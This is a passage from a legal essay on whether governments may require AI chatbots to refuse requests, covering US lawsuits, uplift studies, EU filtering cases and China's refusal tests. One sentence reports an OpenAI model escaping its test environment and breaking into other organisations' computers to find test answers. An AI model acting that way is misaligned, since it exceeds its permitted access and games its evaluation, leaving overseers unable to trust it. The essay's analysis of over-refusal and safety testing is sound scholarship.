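Those figures are OpenAI's own, and they could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, which is a good answer to a claim that the company carelessly helped with an attack. But a plaintiff could argue that 1,800 refusals gave the company many warnings about the user. The number alone can't settle this, because chatbots also refuse harmless requests, and it matters whether any employee looked at the account. If courts treated every refusal as notice of danger, a developer would have a reason to keep fewer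 records or to close accounts after a handful of refusals, which could easily cut off a crime novelist.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than the private plaintiffs. His office opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether ChatGPT had advised Ikner. In June the state sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

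These accusations raise different First Amendment problems. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, and a company can correct a false claim about safety without making its model refuse anything. The aiding-and-abetting claim depends on what ChatGPT told the shooter. Tone expects such claims to fail, as the one against Twitter did in *Taamneh*, if they rest mainly on a company's failure to act. Even if ChatGPT's help was more direct than Twitter's, Florida would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

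In September Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for an emergency order (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Section 842(p) and *Rice* don't support an order that broad. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would deny the sixteen-year-old help with the *Romeo and Juliet* essay because other people had asked about violence.

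The rulings reported so far are procedural. A federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, a judge refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. That ruling may help settle what ChatGPT told her, but not whether the First Amendment protects the answers.

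More courts will face similar questions. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use Florida's suit as a model and legislators to draw on it for ideas about what to ban. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, in separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. If the courts in those states disagree about when a chatbot must refuse, a company that offers one product nationwide may follow the strictest court.

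### Refusals that cost no protected speech

One can apply the older rules by imagining a person who has read the same conversation and gives the same answer. If the state could constitutionally punish that person for the answer, it can require the chatbot to refuse without depriving the user of protected speech.

| Request | Could the state punish a person who gave the answer? | Does a refusal cost protected speech? |
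|---|---|---|
| A user announces a plan to bomb a building and asks how to make the device | Yes, under section 842(p) | No |
| A user whom the developer knows to be acting for a listed foreign terrorist group asks for training | Yes, under the law upheld in *Humanitarian Law Project* | No |
| A user asks for help with a murder from a service designed and sold for that purpose | Probably, under *Rice* | Probably not |
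| An anonymous user asks for complete instructions for a biological weapon and gives no purpose | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A user asks when a building is busiest, after asking about news coverage of shootings | Probably not, unless the conversation reveals a plan | Usually |
| A biology student asks how flu spreads | No | Yes, if users have a right to receive a chatbot's answers |

A law that requires an AI to refuse to act is easier to justify than one that requires it to refuse to explain. Tone describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment and broke into other organisations' computers to find the answers to a test. A law that made an AI agent refuse to break into a hospital's network would regulate conduct, even though the user gives the order in words. But a user who asks how such break-ins work is requesting information, which a security engineer may need to protect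 the hospital.

The comparison with a human helper works only when the conversation, or the way a company sells its product, reveals a criminal purpose. Most attackers have no reason to reveal theirs, so a legislature that wants to stop them has to make the chatbot refuse users nobody knows anything about, including vaccine researchers and students. To defend such a law, the state has to argue that the information itself is too dangerous to give to a stranger, because it can't rely on what the developer knew about the user.

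## Can catastrophic risk justify a required refusal?

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires AI models to refuse substantial help with making a biological or chemical weapon that could kill many people, and fines developers that recklessly fail to build in the refusal. Because the refusal would apply even to strangers who gave no reason for asking, the government would have to argue that the danger outweighs the loss of lawful answers. The government would win easily if Salib is right that users have only a weak right to a model's output, so assume that courts treat that output as protected speech.

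### Which test would a court apply?

The government would ask for intermediate scrutiny and could cite two recent victories. In one, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that effectively banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress feared that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because preventing that collection had nothing to do with the content of the videos, and it noted that TikTok couldn't escape the ban by changing its speech. An AI developer, by contrast, would comply with the weapons law by changing what its model tells people. The Court also contrasted the TikTok law with the ban on training terrorist groups in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which it treated as regulating speech by its function or purpose. The weapons law does that too, so it is probably content-based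 even though its aim is to save lives.

The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The Court didn't rely on this concern, and Lyons thinks the concern should have been enough to strike the law down. The decision is therefore a weak precedent for a law that is openly about content.

The other victory is the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires a commercial website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six of the nine justices upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that children have no right to see such material, that a state may therefore demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. To use this reasoning, the government would have to show that the First Amendment doesn't protect weapons-related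 help for at least some users. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, warns against reading the decision broadly.

*Chiles v. Salazar*, the conversion therapy case from March 2026, makes a broad reading even harder. The U.S. Supreme Court required "persuasive" historical evidence to recognise a new category of less protected speech. It also refused to let Colorado combine several old traditions, such as malpractice suits and medical licensing, into one exception. No long tradition of restricting technical answers to strangers comes to mind, and the government would have trouble assembling one from the laws on bomb-making and nuclear secrets.

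*Chiles* recognizes one exception that could help the government. Strict scrutiny doesn't apply when a law restricts speech because the speech has "a close causal connection" to a separate crime, as an offer to sell contraband does. Making a biological weapon is a crime, so coaching a known attacker would qualify. When the request comes from someone whose plans are unknown, there may be no crime to connect the answer to. The government could reply that complete, working instructions have so little lawful use that the connection is always close. That argument is plausible for complete instructions but much less so for "substantial help", which might include fixing a problem with an ordinary laboratory procedure.

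In a separate opinion in *Chiles*, which Justice Sotomayor joined, Justice Elena Kagan suggested that a content-based law may sometimes deserve a milder test if it is neutral between viewpoints and there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas. The weapons law seems to fit, because it withholds the same technical help from everyone, whatever their politics. But Kagan was writing about medical care and left the question open even there. She also does not relax the test readily. She dissented in *Paxton* because the Texas law burdened adults' protected speech on the basis of its content, and Howe (2025), in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, reports her conclusion that this required strict scrutiny.

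Strict scrutiny is therefore the most likely test, and Mark and Scher expect it to apply to rules that filter text about biological weapons. The *Paxton* majority called this test "almost always fatal in fact", but governments have sometimes passed it when national security was at stake. The government won *Humanitarian Law Project*, which *Chiles* describes as a case that demanded strict scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the TikTok law after assuming that strict scrutiny applied, though the Supreme Court later upheld it under the milder test.

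### How good is the evidence of danger?

Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, but the government would have more trouble showing that AI models add to the danger. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the research didn't show that the games caused violence. The Court was more trusting in *TikTok*. It had no proof that China had ever used the app to get Americans' data, but it accepted the risk as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and said that courts owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". The Court applied the milder test in *TikTok*, but it took part of its reasoning about deference from *Humanitarian Law Project*, where it had applied a more demanding one. A state legislature that passed the same weapons law would have a weaker claim to deference on national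 security.

Models have done very well on written tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that does well on tests may not be much use to an untrained person, so researchers have started to measure uplift directly by comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

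Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much AI models help novices with biology work done on a computer. They gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those who could use AI models did better than those who had only the internet, and even outperformed experts. The models' existing safeguards didn't prevent this.

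The results were different in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

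Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69 per cent against 55 per cent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

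Only nine people finished, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would finish without AI, the central estimate is that about 87 would finish with it, and the plausible range is about 46 to 155.

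Two features of the trial limit what a court could infer from it. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, so their success rates are weak evidence of anyone's chance of making a weapon. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help. Otherwise, the trial suits the legal question rather well because the companies' safety classifiers were off, so the difference between the groups roughly measures the help that blocking would have withheld.

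The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about deferring to predictions. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to finish.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and comes first. If that is right, the best experiments have studied the wrong group. Refusals would also do more harm to lawful users, because trained biologists have the most lawful questions to ask.

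The developers' findings support the government's case. Anthropic's warning about Fable 5 is more credible because the company annoyed its customers by acting on it. However, a company may also benefit from a reputation for building powerful models, and nobody has cross-examined Anthropic's researchers. The evidence would probably satisfy a court as deferential as the one in *TikTok*, at least for the most capable models, but not a court that wanted the kind of proof California lacked in the video game case.

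### Would a refusal stop an attacker?

Some determined users will get past any safeguard. The law could still reduce the risk if attackers who were refused could not get the same help elsewhere.

Open-weight models are the main difficulty. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing. Mark and Scher worry that releasing a dangerous model this way would give attackers resources they now lack. A law that covered only chatbots that companies run on their own computers wouldn't prevent this. If the law also covered open-weight models, developers would have to do more than train them to refuse. They would have to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or not release the model, which would deny it to every lawful user. Developers abroad might ignore the law.

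Suppose 100 people with violent plans ask American chatbots for help over a decade. The chatbots refuse 90 of them, and 60 of those then find an open-weight model that is just as good. The law has kept at most 30 from getting the help they wanted. If the open model is much worse, the figure is closer to 90. The benefit therefore depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of the unrestricted ones, and that lead can change within months.

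A challenger could argue that such a large gap shows the law isn't really about safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *TikTok*, holding that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". It took those words from a case that applied strict scrutiny, so they should help the government here too. But Congress would need a good reason for exempting American open-weight models, since these are easier to misuse than a chatbot whose developer can watch for abuse. An exemption that protected an industry from foreign competition, for example, would make the law look less like an emergency measure.

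### Could a less restrictive law do as well?

The government must also show that less restrictive alternatives would be less effective. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court recalled that the federal government had failed to do this in 2004, when it defended criminal penalties for putting material harmful to minors online. It had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less effectively than the penalties.

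Congress could instead regulate the materials for a weapon. It could require companies that make DNA to order to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This would restrict the sale of a physical product without restricting textbooks or chatbots. The laboratory trial offers some support for this approach, because most participants failed even with the materials in front of them, which suggests that the physical work is a serious obstacle. But DNA screening does nothing about chemical weapons, which would need separate controls on ingredients, and it can't stop someone who already has legitimate access to what they need. The government could reasonably argue that refusals and screening stop different people, so neither replaces the other.

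Congress could also rely on existing laws that punish anyone who tries to make such a weapon, which withhold no information. Punishment is the right answer to most crimes, but it is a poor one to an attack that might kill thousands, because it comes too late for the victims and may not deter someone who expects to die.

Verified access is the most promising way to narrow a refusal law. The chatbot would refuse by default but answer researchers who had proved who they were and why they needed the information, much as OpenAI does under its scheme. This test would be harder to pass than the age check in *Paxton*, because any adult can prove their age with an identity document, but a retired virologist or an undergraduate may be unable to prove a professional need. Someone would also have to judge whether a need was good enough. If the statute left that to the developer's "sole discretion", as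 OpenAI's terms do, a court would probably want clearer criteria. Even so, the exception would reduce what the law withholds, and a government that left it out would struggle to explain why.

A duty of reasonable care would let developers choose their own methods, such as vetting users, monitoring accounts or filtering training data. But if the duty is vague, a cautious company may refuse more than it would under an order to refuse, and the *Pappert* court counted such overblocking against the law. How much a duty of care restricts speech depends largely on what a plaintiff has to prove. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted Colorado's ban with malpractice suits, in which a patient must show that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury. The Court noted that such requirements can leave "breathing room" for speech. A duty of care that leads to liability only after proven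 harm would leave more room for speech than a fine for each forbidden answer.

Waiting for harm is risky because the company might not be able to pay for it. If an attack did $500 billion of damage and the developer was worth $50 billion, the threat of a lawsuit would lead the developer to consider only a tenth of the loss. This is a good argument for acting before a catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to most of the harms that people sue chatbot companies over.

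Mark and Scher point to *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a speech restriction under strict scrutiny and explained that narrow tailoring doesn't mean perfect tailoring. They suggest that legislators base the definition of dangerous help on the risk frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. This would help show that a rule is workable. But the companies wrote those frameworks for voluntary use, and Anthropic has deliberately blocked some benign requests as a safety margin. Congress would have a harder time defending that margin than Anthropic does, because the First Amendment applies to Congress and not to private companies.

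### If the answer is in a library

Opponents of the weapons law can say that refusing is pointless because attackers will find the information elsewhere. Defenders can reply that if it's so easy to find, lawful users lose almost nothing when a chatbot withholds it. Both are right, and each point weakens the other. The harder the information is to find, the more harm a refusal prevents and the more lawful users lose.

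An example shows how they compare. Suppose that 100,000 lawful users a year ask for something the law forbids, and that the answer is worth $20 to each of them. Those who can find it elsewhere lose only $1 worth of time if the chatbot refuses. Suppose also that if every would-be attacker got the answer, the expected harm would be $3 million. Let *q* be the share of people, lawful or not, who can't get the answer from any other source. Then:

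harm prevented = $3,000,000 × q

loss to lawful users = 100,000 × [$20 × q + $1 × (1 − q)]

| Share who can't find the answer elsewhere | Expected harm prevented | Loss to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30,000 | $119,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 | $290,000 |
| 90% | $2,700,000 | $1,810,000 |

With these figures, refusing does more good than harm once *q* is above about 9 per cent. Below that, it mainly wastes lawful users' time, which is a reason to exclude information that is already public, as California's SB 53 does. Above that level, scarcity alone does little to determine whether refusing is justified, because it raises both the benefit and the harm of refusing. If the expected harm were $1 million instead of $3 million, refusing would do more harm than good at every level of availability.

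The formula assumes that attackers and lawful users have equally good alternatives, which often won't be true. A vaccine researcher has colleagues and a university library. An attacker working alone may have neither, so the refusal hinders the attacker a lot and the researcher only a little. The reverse is true when the attacker has a doctorate in microbiology, particularly if the lawful users are students.

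A court should also compare what a person can achieve with the model and without it, not merely check whether each fact is available online. A model can bring scattered facts together, as the hydrogen bomb article in the *Progressive* case did, but it can also explain them to a beginner and suggest what went wrong when something fails. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of this extra help, because their comparison group could use the whole internet and still did worse.

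### Small chances of enormous harm

The argument from catastrophic risk is usually about expected harm. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* of an attack that only AI help makes possible, that it would kill 100,000 people, and that required refusals would prevent a fifth of such attacks. Suppose also that the law blocks a million lawful requests a year, each worth $20, for a total cost of $20 million. The expected number of lives saved each year is:

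p × 100,000 × 0.2

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the law saves 20 lives a year on average, at a cost of $1 million each. American safety regulators often value a life at $10 million or more, so the law would be well worth its cost. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the law saves an average of one life every five years, at a cost of $100 million. The break-even point is about 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows whether the real figure is above or below it. A decade without an attack would be unsurprising at any of these probabilities.

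Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost anything. Suppose the disaster would kill a billion people and its annual probability is only 1 in 10 million. The expected benefit is again 20 lives a year, although the probability is now little more than a guess. With slightly larger guesses, one could defend a ban on all biology questions, or even on biology degrees. The same reasoning can also count against the law. If there were a 1 in 10 million chance each year that refusals would delay a vaccine and a billion people would die as a result, the law would cause 100 expected deaths a year while preventing 20.

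This is a serious objection to relying on the multiplication alone, but it is less damaging to a legal test that requires evidence first. *TikTok* required a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and a made-up probability doesn't meet that standard. But as Mark and Scher point out, *Humanitarian Law Project* didn't require proof that either terrorist group in the case was about to attack the United States. The government would have to produce something like the uplift studies, on current models, but wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe.

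Courts are also wary of this kind of cost-benefit analysis. In its 2010 decision on depictions of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to let the government place speech outside the First Amendment by weighing its value against its harm to society. Such analysis can help legislators decide whether a law is worth passing, but it can't replace strict scrutiny.

Critics also fear that the category will expand. A legislature that has required refusals for weapons of mass destruction may add ordinary explosives, then hacking, then drugs, pointing to the previous law each time. The suicide and sexual content laws show that legislators already want refusals for much more than catastrophes. *Chiles* also gives a reason to worry about trusting expert opinion. The Court recalled that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and that on Colorado's theory a state could have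 banned counsellors from affirming gay clients. Weapons instructions don't express a viewpoint in the same way, but scientific opinion about which biology is dangerous can also change.

How much the category expands may depend on how a court upholds the first law. If it declares "dangerous technical information" unprotected, later legislatures will try to fit their own concerns into that phrase. If it applies strict scrutiny and upholds the law because of evidence about specific weapons, the next law will need evidence of its own. The Supreme Court took the second approach in *TikTok*, where it stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding". Congress could add a safeguard by letting the weapons law expire after three years unless new uplift studies supported renewing it.

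### Testing and licensing before release

Congress could require a licence before a model's release instead of fining developers for their models' outputs. A model would get the licence only if it refused weapons-related requests in government tests. This would catch a dangerous model before anyone could use it, which matters most for open-weight models because a developer can't recall them. Licensing would also be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, list four safeguards it would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify denying a licence. Without clear standards, an official who disliked a company's politics could delay its model and cite safety as the reason.

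Quick decisions may be the hardest of these to provide. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and the agency takes 60 days to review its successor, the delay affects 6 billion answers. Users would still have the old model during the review, so they would lose only the improvement. But with an annual release cycle, they would go without it for about a sixth of each year, and nearly all the affected answers would be unrelated to weapons.

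Mark and Scher also argue that safety tests are aimed at conduct rather than speech. These tests check whether a model seeks power, deceives its developers or has dangerous capabilities. If a court accepted this argument and treated the tests as content-neutral, intermediate scrutiny would apply and the government might not need the procedural safeguards. They contrast such tests with the way the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 avoids criticizing the Communist Party.

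The argument works well for tests of what an AI agent does, such as whether it breaks out of its test environment. It works badly for a test of whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, because the model can fail only by producing certain words. Mark and Scher say that blocking such instructions is more like banning conduct, but they accept that the instructions would still be speech and that a filter for them would probably face strict scrutiny. *Chiles*, decided after they wrote, makes it harder to defend treating the instructions as conduct.

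Mark and Scher also consider the objection that required tests could change lawful answers by accident. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure computer code can make it respond maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, and that safety training can worsen political bias. A developer that retrained its model to pass a weapons test might therefore also change the model's answers on other subjects. They expect a better understanding of models to reduce such side effects. Until then, the agency could compare a model's answers to ordinary questions before and after the retraining, though a court might be uneasy about officials examining the political content of a chatbot's answers.

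In *Chiles*, the Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications and not with the opinions they may express. Congress could license developers similarly, by requiring competent security staff, protection against theft of the model and a record of testing for weapons-related capabilities. Such a licence wouldn't depend on the model's answers, so it would be much easier to defend under *Chiles* than one that did. But a company could meet those conditions and still release a model that helped with weapons, unless the law also required it to act on the test results.

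## How do Europe and China treat required filtering?

American judges choose between several tests for a speech law, and they usually strike down laws under the strictest one. European courts apply a similar test to most speech restrictions, whatever their type, by weighing the speech against what the law protects. They let a legislature require a filter if the legislature also protects lawful material that the filter might block. China makes AI companies refuse a broad range of political content, but it also sets a numerical limit on over-refusal. None of the American laws discussed so far sets such a limit.

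### How European courts weigh speech

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the Convention. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedom, and the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg gives it the same meaning. Both texts state the right to receive information, which Americans have to derive from cases such as *Lamont*.

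Neither article is absolute. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. It is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, no equally effective measure would restrict speech less, and the harm to speech does not outweigh the benefit. A European court reviewing a law that led chatbots to block the biology student's question about flu would look for a narrower rule, as an American court would under strict scrutiny. But the government would start from a better position, because European courts often treat the competing interest as a right of equal rank. The Strasbourg court also gives some speech, including Holocaust denial, no protection.

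### Filters for music and film

A Belgian court ordered Scarlet, an internet provider, to stop its customers from sharing copyrighted music. In *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL* (2011), the Court of Justice held that EU law forbids such an order. The order would have required a filter that checked all communications on Scarlet's network, for every customer, as a preventive measure, at Scarlet's sole expense and for an unlimited time. The court also worried that the filter might not adequately distinguish lawful files from unlawful ones and might block both, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

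The EU later passed a copyright directive that made large sharing platforms liable for what their users upload. To escape liability, a platform must make its "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down this requirement, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads automatically.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's institutions argued that the legislature was not responsible for any loss of speech. The Court of Justice disagreed. Nobody at the hearing could name a practical alternative to automatic filters, so the court treated the filtering as a direct consequence of the liability rule and held the legislature responsible for it. The *Pappert* court had reasoned similarly about Pennsylvania's internet providers, but the Court of Justice's reading of EU law binds courts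 in every member state.

The court nevertheless upheld the directive, because it came with safeguards:

- Platforms must not block lawful uploads, and users may quote, criticise and parody protected works.
- A platform needs to act only on works that copyright owners have identified, and it doesn't have to block anything whose illegality it would have to assess independently.
- Users can complain about a block, have a person review it, and go to an outside mediator or a court.

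The first safeguard reverses the usual incentive, at least in law. A platform only has to make its best efforts to stop infringement, but the court interpreted the directive as requiring it to actually protect lawful uploads. No filter can do this perfectly, so the directive also needs a way to correct mistakes. Platforms still have a financial incentive to block too much, since a missed infringement can lead to damages, while a wrongful block may lead only to a complaint.

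*Poland* suggests that an EU law requiring chatbots to block help with making pathogens more transmissible would need similar safeguards. It would have to protect textbook answers explicitly and give the student a way to challenge a refusal. The comparison isn't exact because copyright owners can send a platform a list of songs, while nobody can list every dangerous question about a virus in advance.

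### Twenty comments about a ferry company

In January 2006 Delfi, one of Estonia's largest news sites, reported that a ferry company had destroyed some ice roads across the frozen sea. Readers posted 20 threatening or abusive comments about a man connected with the company, one of them full of antisemitic stereotypes. Delfi removed them as soon as his lawyers complained, about six weeks later. Estonia's courts still held Delfi liable, ruling that it should have removed the comments without waiting for a complaint, and awarded him €320.

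The Strasbourg court upheld this result in *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015). It stressed that Delfi was a large, professionally run business that had invited the comments, and that most of them were plainly hate speech or incitement, recognisable without legal analysis. It said the case did not concern discussion forums or social media platforms that offer no content of their own. According to a commentary published by LSE, the court did not consider it "private censorship" to make a large news portal limit such speech.

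In *Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia*, judges Sajó and Tsotsoria (2015) dissented and quoted Balkin's definition of collateral censorship. They argued that a site could comply only by monitoring every comment, and that the safest course would be to stop accepting comments. They expected sites to deliberately block too much, without the protections of a trial. They also recalled that the authorities arrested the printer of Jonathan Swift's anonymous political pamphlets, the *Drapier's Letters*, while Swift went on preaching undisturbed.

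Delfi's later experience doesn't fully support the warning. Estonia's government told the court that the site still allowed anonymous comments, and that the monthly number had risen from 190,000 in 2009 to 300,000 in 2013. Delfi was deleting 7 to 10 per cent of them, but the figures don't show how many of the deleted comments were lawful. The site may have kept its comments open because the award was small, and a company that risked hundreds of thousands of euros for each mistake might well have closed them.

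An AI developer has more control over its chatbot's answers than Delfi had over its readers' comments, and it usually runs the service for profit. A European court could therefore let a state hold the developer liable for plainly unlawful output, even if nobody had complained first. *Delfi* gives much less support for penalising an answer about how flu spreads, which is neither hateful nor unlawful.

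### Rights without a speaker

People wrote the comments on Delfi and chose what to upload to the sharing platforms, so these cases don't establish that European law protects a chatbot's answer. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) sees a difficulty in the European wording. The First Amendment forbids government to abridge speech without mentioning a speaker, but Articles 10 and 11 give the right to "everyone", which suggests that someone must hold it. The Strasbourg court has extended Article 10 to companies, especially in the media. But Bassini doubts that courts can simply attribute a model's output to its programmers, because the model can produce things they never specified.

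Bassini proposes starting from the listener. Speech can deserve protection without a human speaker, even though copyright requires a human author. Bassini thinks that, of the usual reasons for protecting speech, distrust of government applies best to AI, because officials have the same motive to suppress criticism whether a person or a machine wrote it.

European courts have barely considered the question. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights described the right to receive information as a right to receive what others are willing to impart. A defender of a refusal law could argue that a model isn't willing to impart anything. The student could answer that the developer is willing, since it offered a chatbot that would have replied if the law had allowed it.

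A developer that claims editorial freedom may weaken its other defences in Europe, as it may under Section 230. Bassini notes that the EU has protected internet hosts since 2000 on the assumption that their role is technical, automatic and passive. A company that trains a model and shapes its answers hardly fits that description.

### The nudification ban

On December 2, 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* reports that members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

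The banned material includes images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reproduces Parliament's account of the deal. A company may not market an AI system whose purpose is to create such material, or any system that lacks "reasonable safety measures" to prevent its creation. Nobody may deploy a system to create it.

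The second rule matters most for general-purpose image generators. The ban doesn't mention refusals, and a company could try to comply by removing nude images from its training data. But in practice, a model that can still produce realistic nudes of real people will almost certainly have to refuse some requests. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises companies to consider filtering both requests and outputs.

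The AI Act's prohibition is milder than Minnesota's law in two ways. It exempts images made with consent, and a company that took reasonable measures shouldn't be liable merely because one user got past them. That reduces the incentive to block every borderline picture. But breaching the prohibition can bring the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a company unsure what counts as "reasonable" will still be cautious.

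Consent also creates a problem that did not arise in *Poland*, where the court was partly reassured that platforms didn't have to assess difficult cases themselves. Image software can't verify consent, so a company will probably refuse nearly all realistic nude edits of real people, including those that an adult wants of herself. A European court would probably accept this loss because it is limited to a narrow kind of image and the victim's privacy carries as much weight as the user's freedom of expression. The case for blocking child abuse material is even stronger because no child can consent to it.

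The legislative process left little time to discuss such questions. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't contain the ban, which the member states' governments first introduced in March 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but complains that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions.

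### The code of practice

In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and reduce them to a level they can justify as acceptable. The chapter mentions training a model to refuse as one possible measure, along with filtering its training data or limiting who can use it. Developers choose which measures to use, as they do under California's SB 53.

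The copyright chapter comes closer to requiring refusals. Signatories promise proportionate technical safeguards to keep a model from reproducing protected works unlawfully. If a user asks for the full text of a recent novel that the model has memorised, the obvious safeguard is to refuse. The directive's protections for quotation and parody apply to platforms that host users' uploads, so they don't automatically extend to AI models.

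### China's two lists of questions

China's approach is far more specific. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, set a test for refusals. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, kept the test and took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the process by which public chatbots register with regulators, so companies take a considerable risk by ignoring it.

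China's basic rule is surprisingly permissive. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and must answer everything else. To test this, the company prepares two lists of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.

The first list contains questions the model should refuse. It covers 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of the risks concern what the standard calls socialist core values:

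- inciting subversion of the state
- harming national security or the national image
- inciting separatism or undermining social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence or obscenity
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that Chinese law prohibits

The other nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or region.

The second list contains questions the model should answer. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

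The tester then draws at least 300 questions from each list. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

This resembles the tolerated error rate that Amer, Kinczel and Long recommend. A company that refused everything would fail in China but would satisfy California's rule on suicide content. An American legislature could adopt the second list without any of China's forbidden subjects.

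But the company writes the questions, which weakens the limit on over-refusal. If its second list of 500 includes ten questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the model can refuse all ten and still pass, because they make up only 2 per cent of the list. The company could also move those questions to the first list by arguing that an answer would harm the national image. For a specialised chatbot, whole subjects outside its field may even count as questions to refuse.

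The limit also does not protect the user from a slanted answer. In a separate test, at least 90 per cent of a model's answers must be free of 31 risks, including the 17 above. A model that describes China's political system in purely official terms can pass both tests, but one that answers frankly may fail the second. TC260 also told companies to check what users type, to guide the model towards "positive" content.

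China's priorities differ from those in the American debate over catastrophic risk. TC260 warned companies that people might use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the 17 risks on the refusal list don't specifically include these dangers. In China, the student's question about flu should get an answer, but a question about Taiwanese independence may well not.

### What Chinese models refuse

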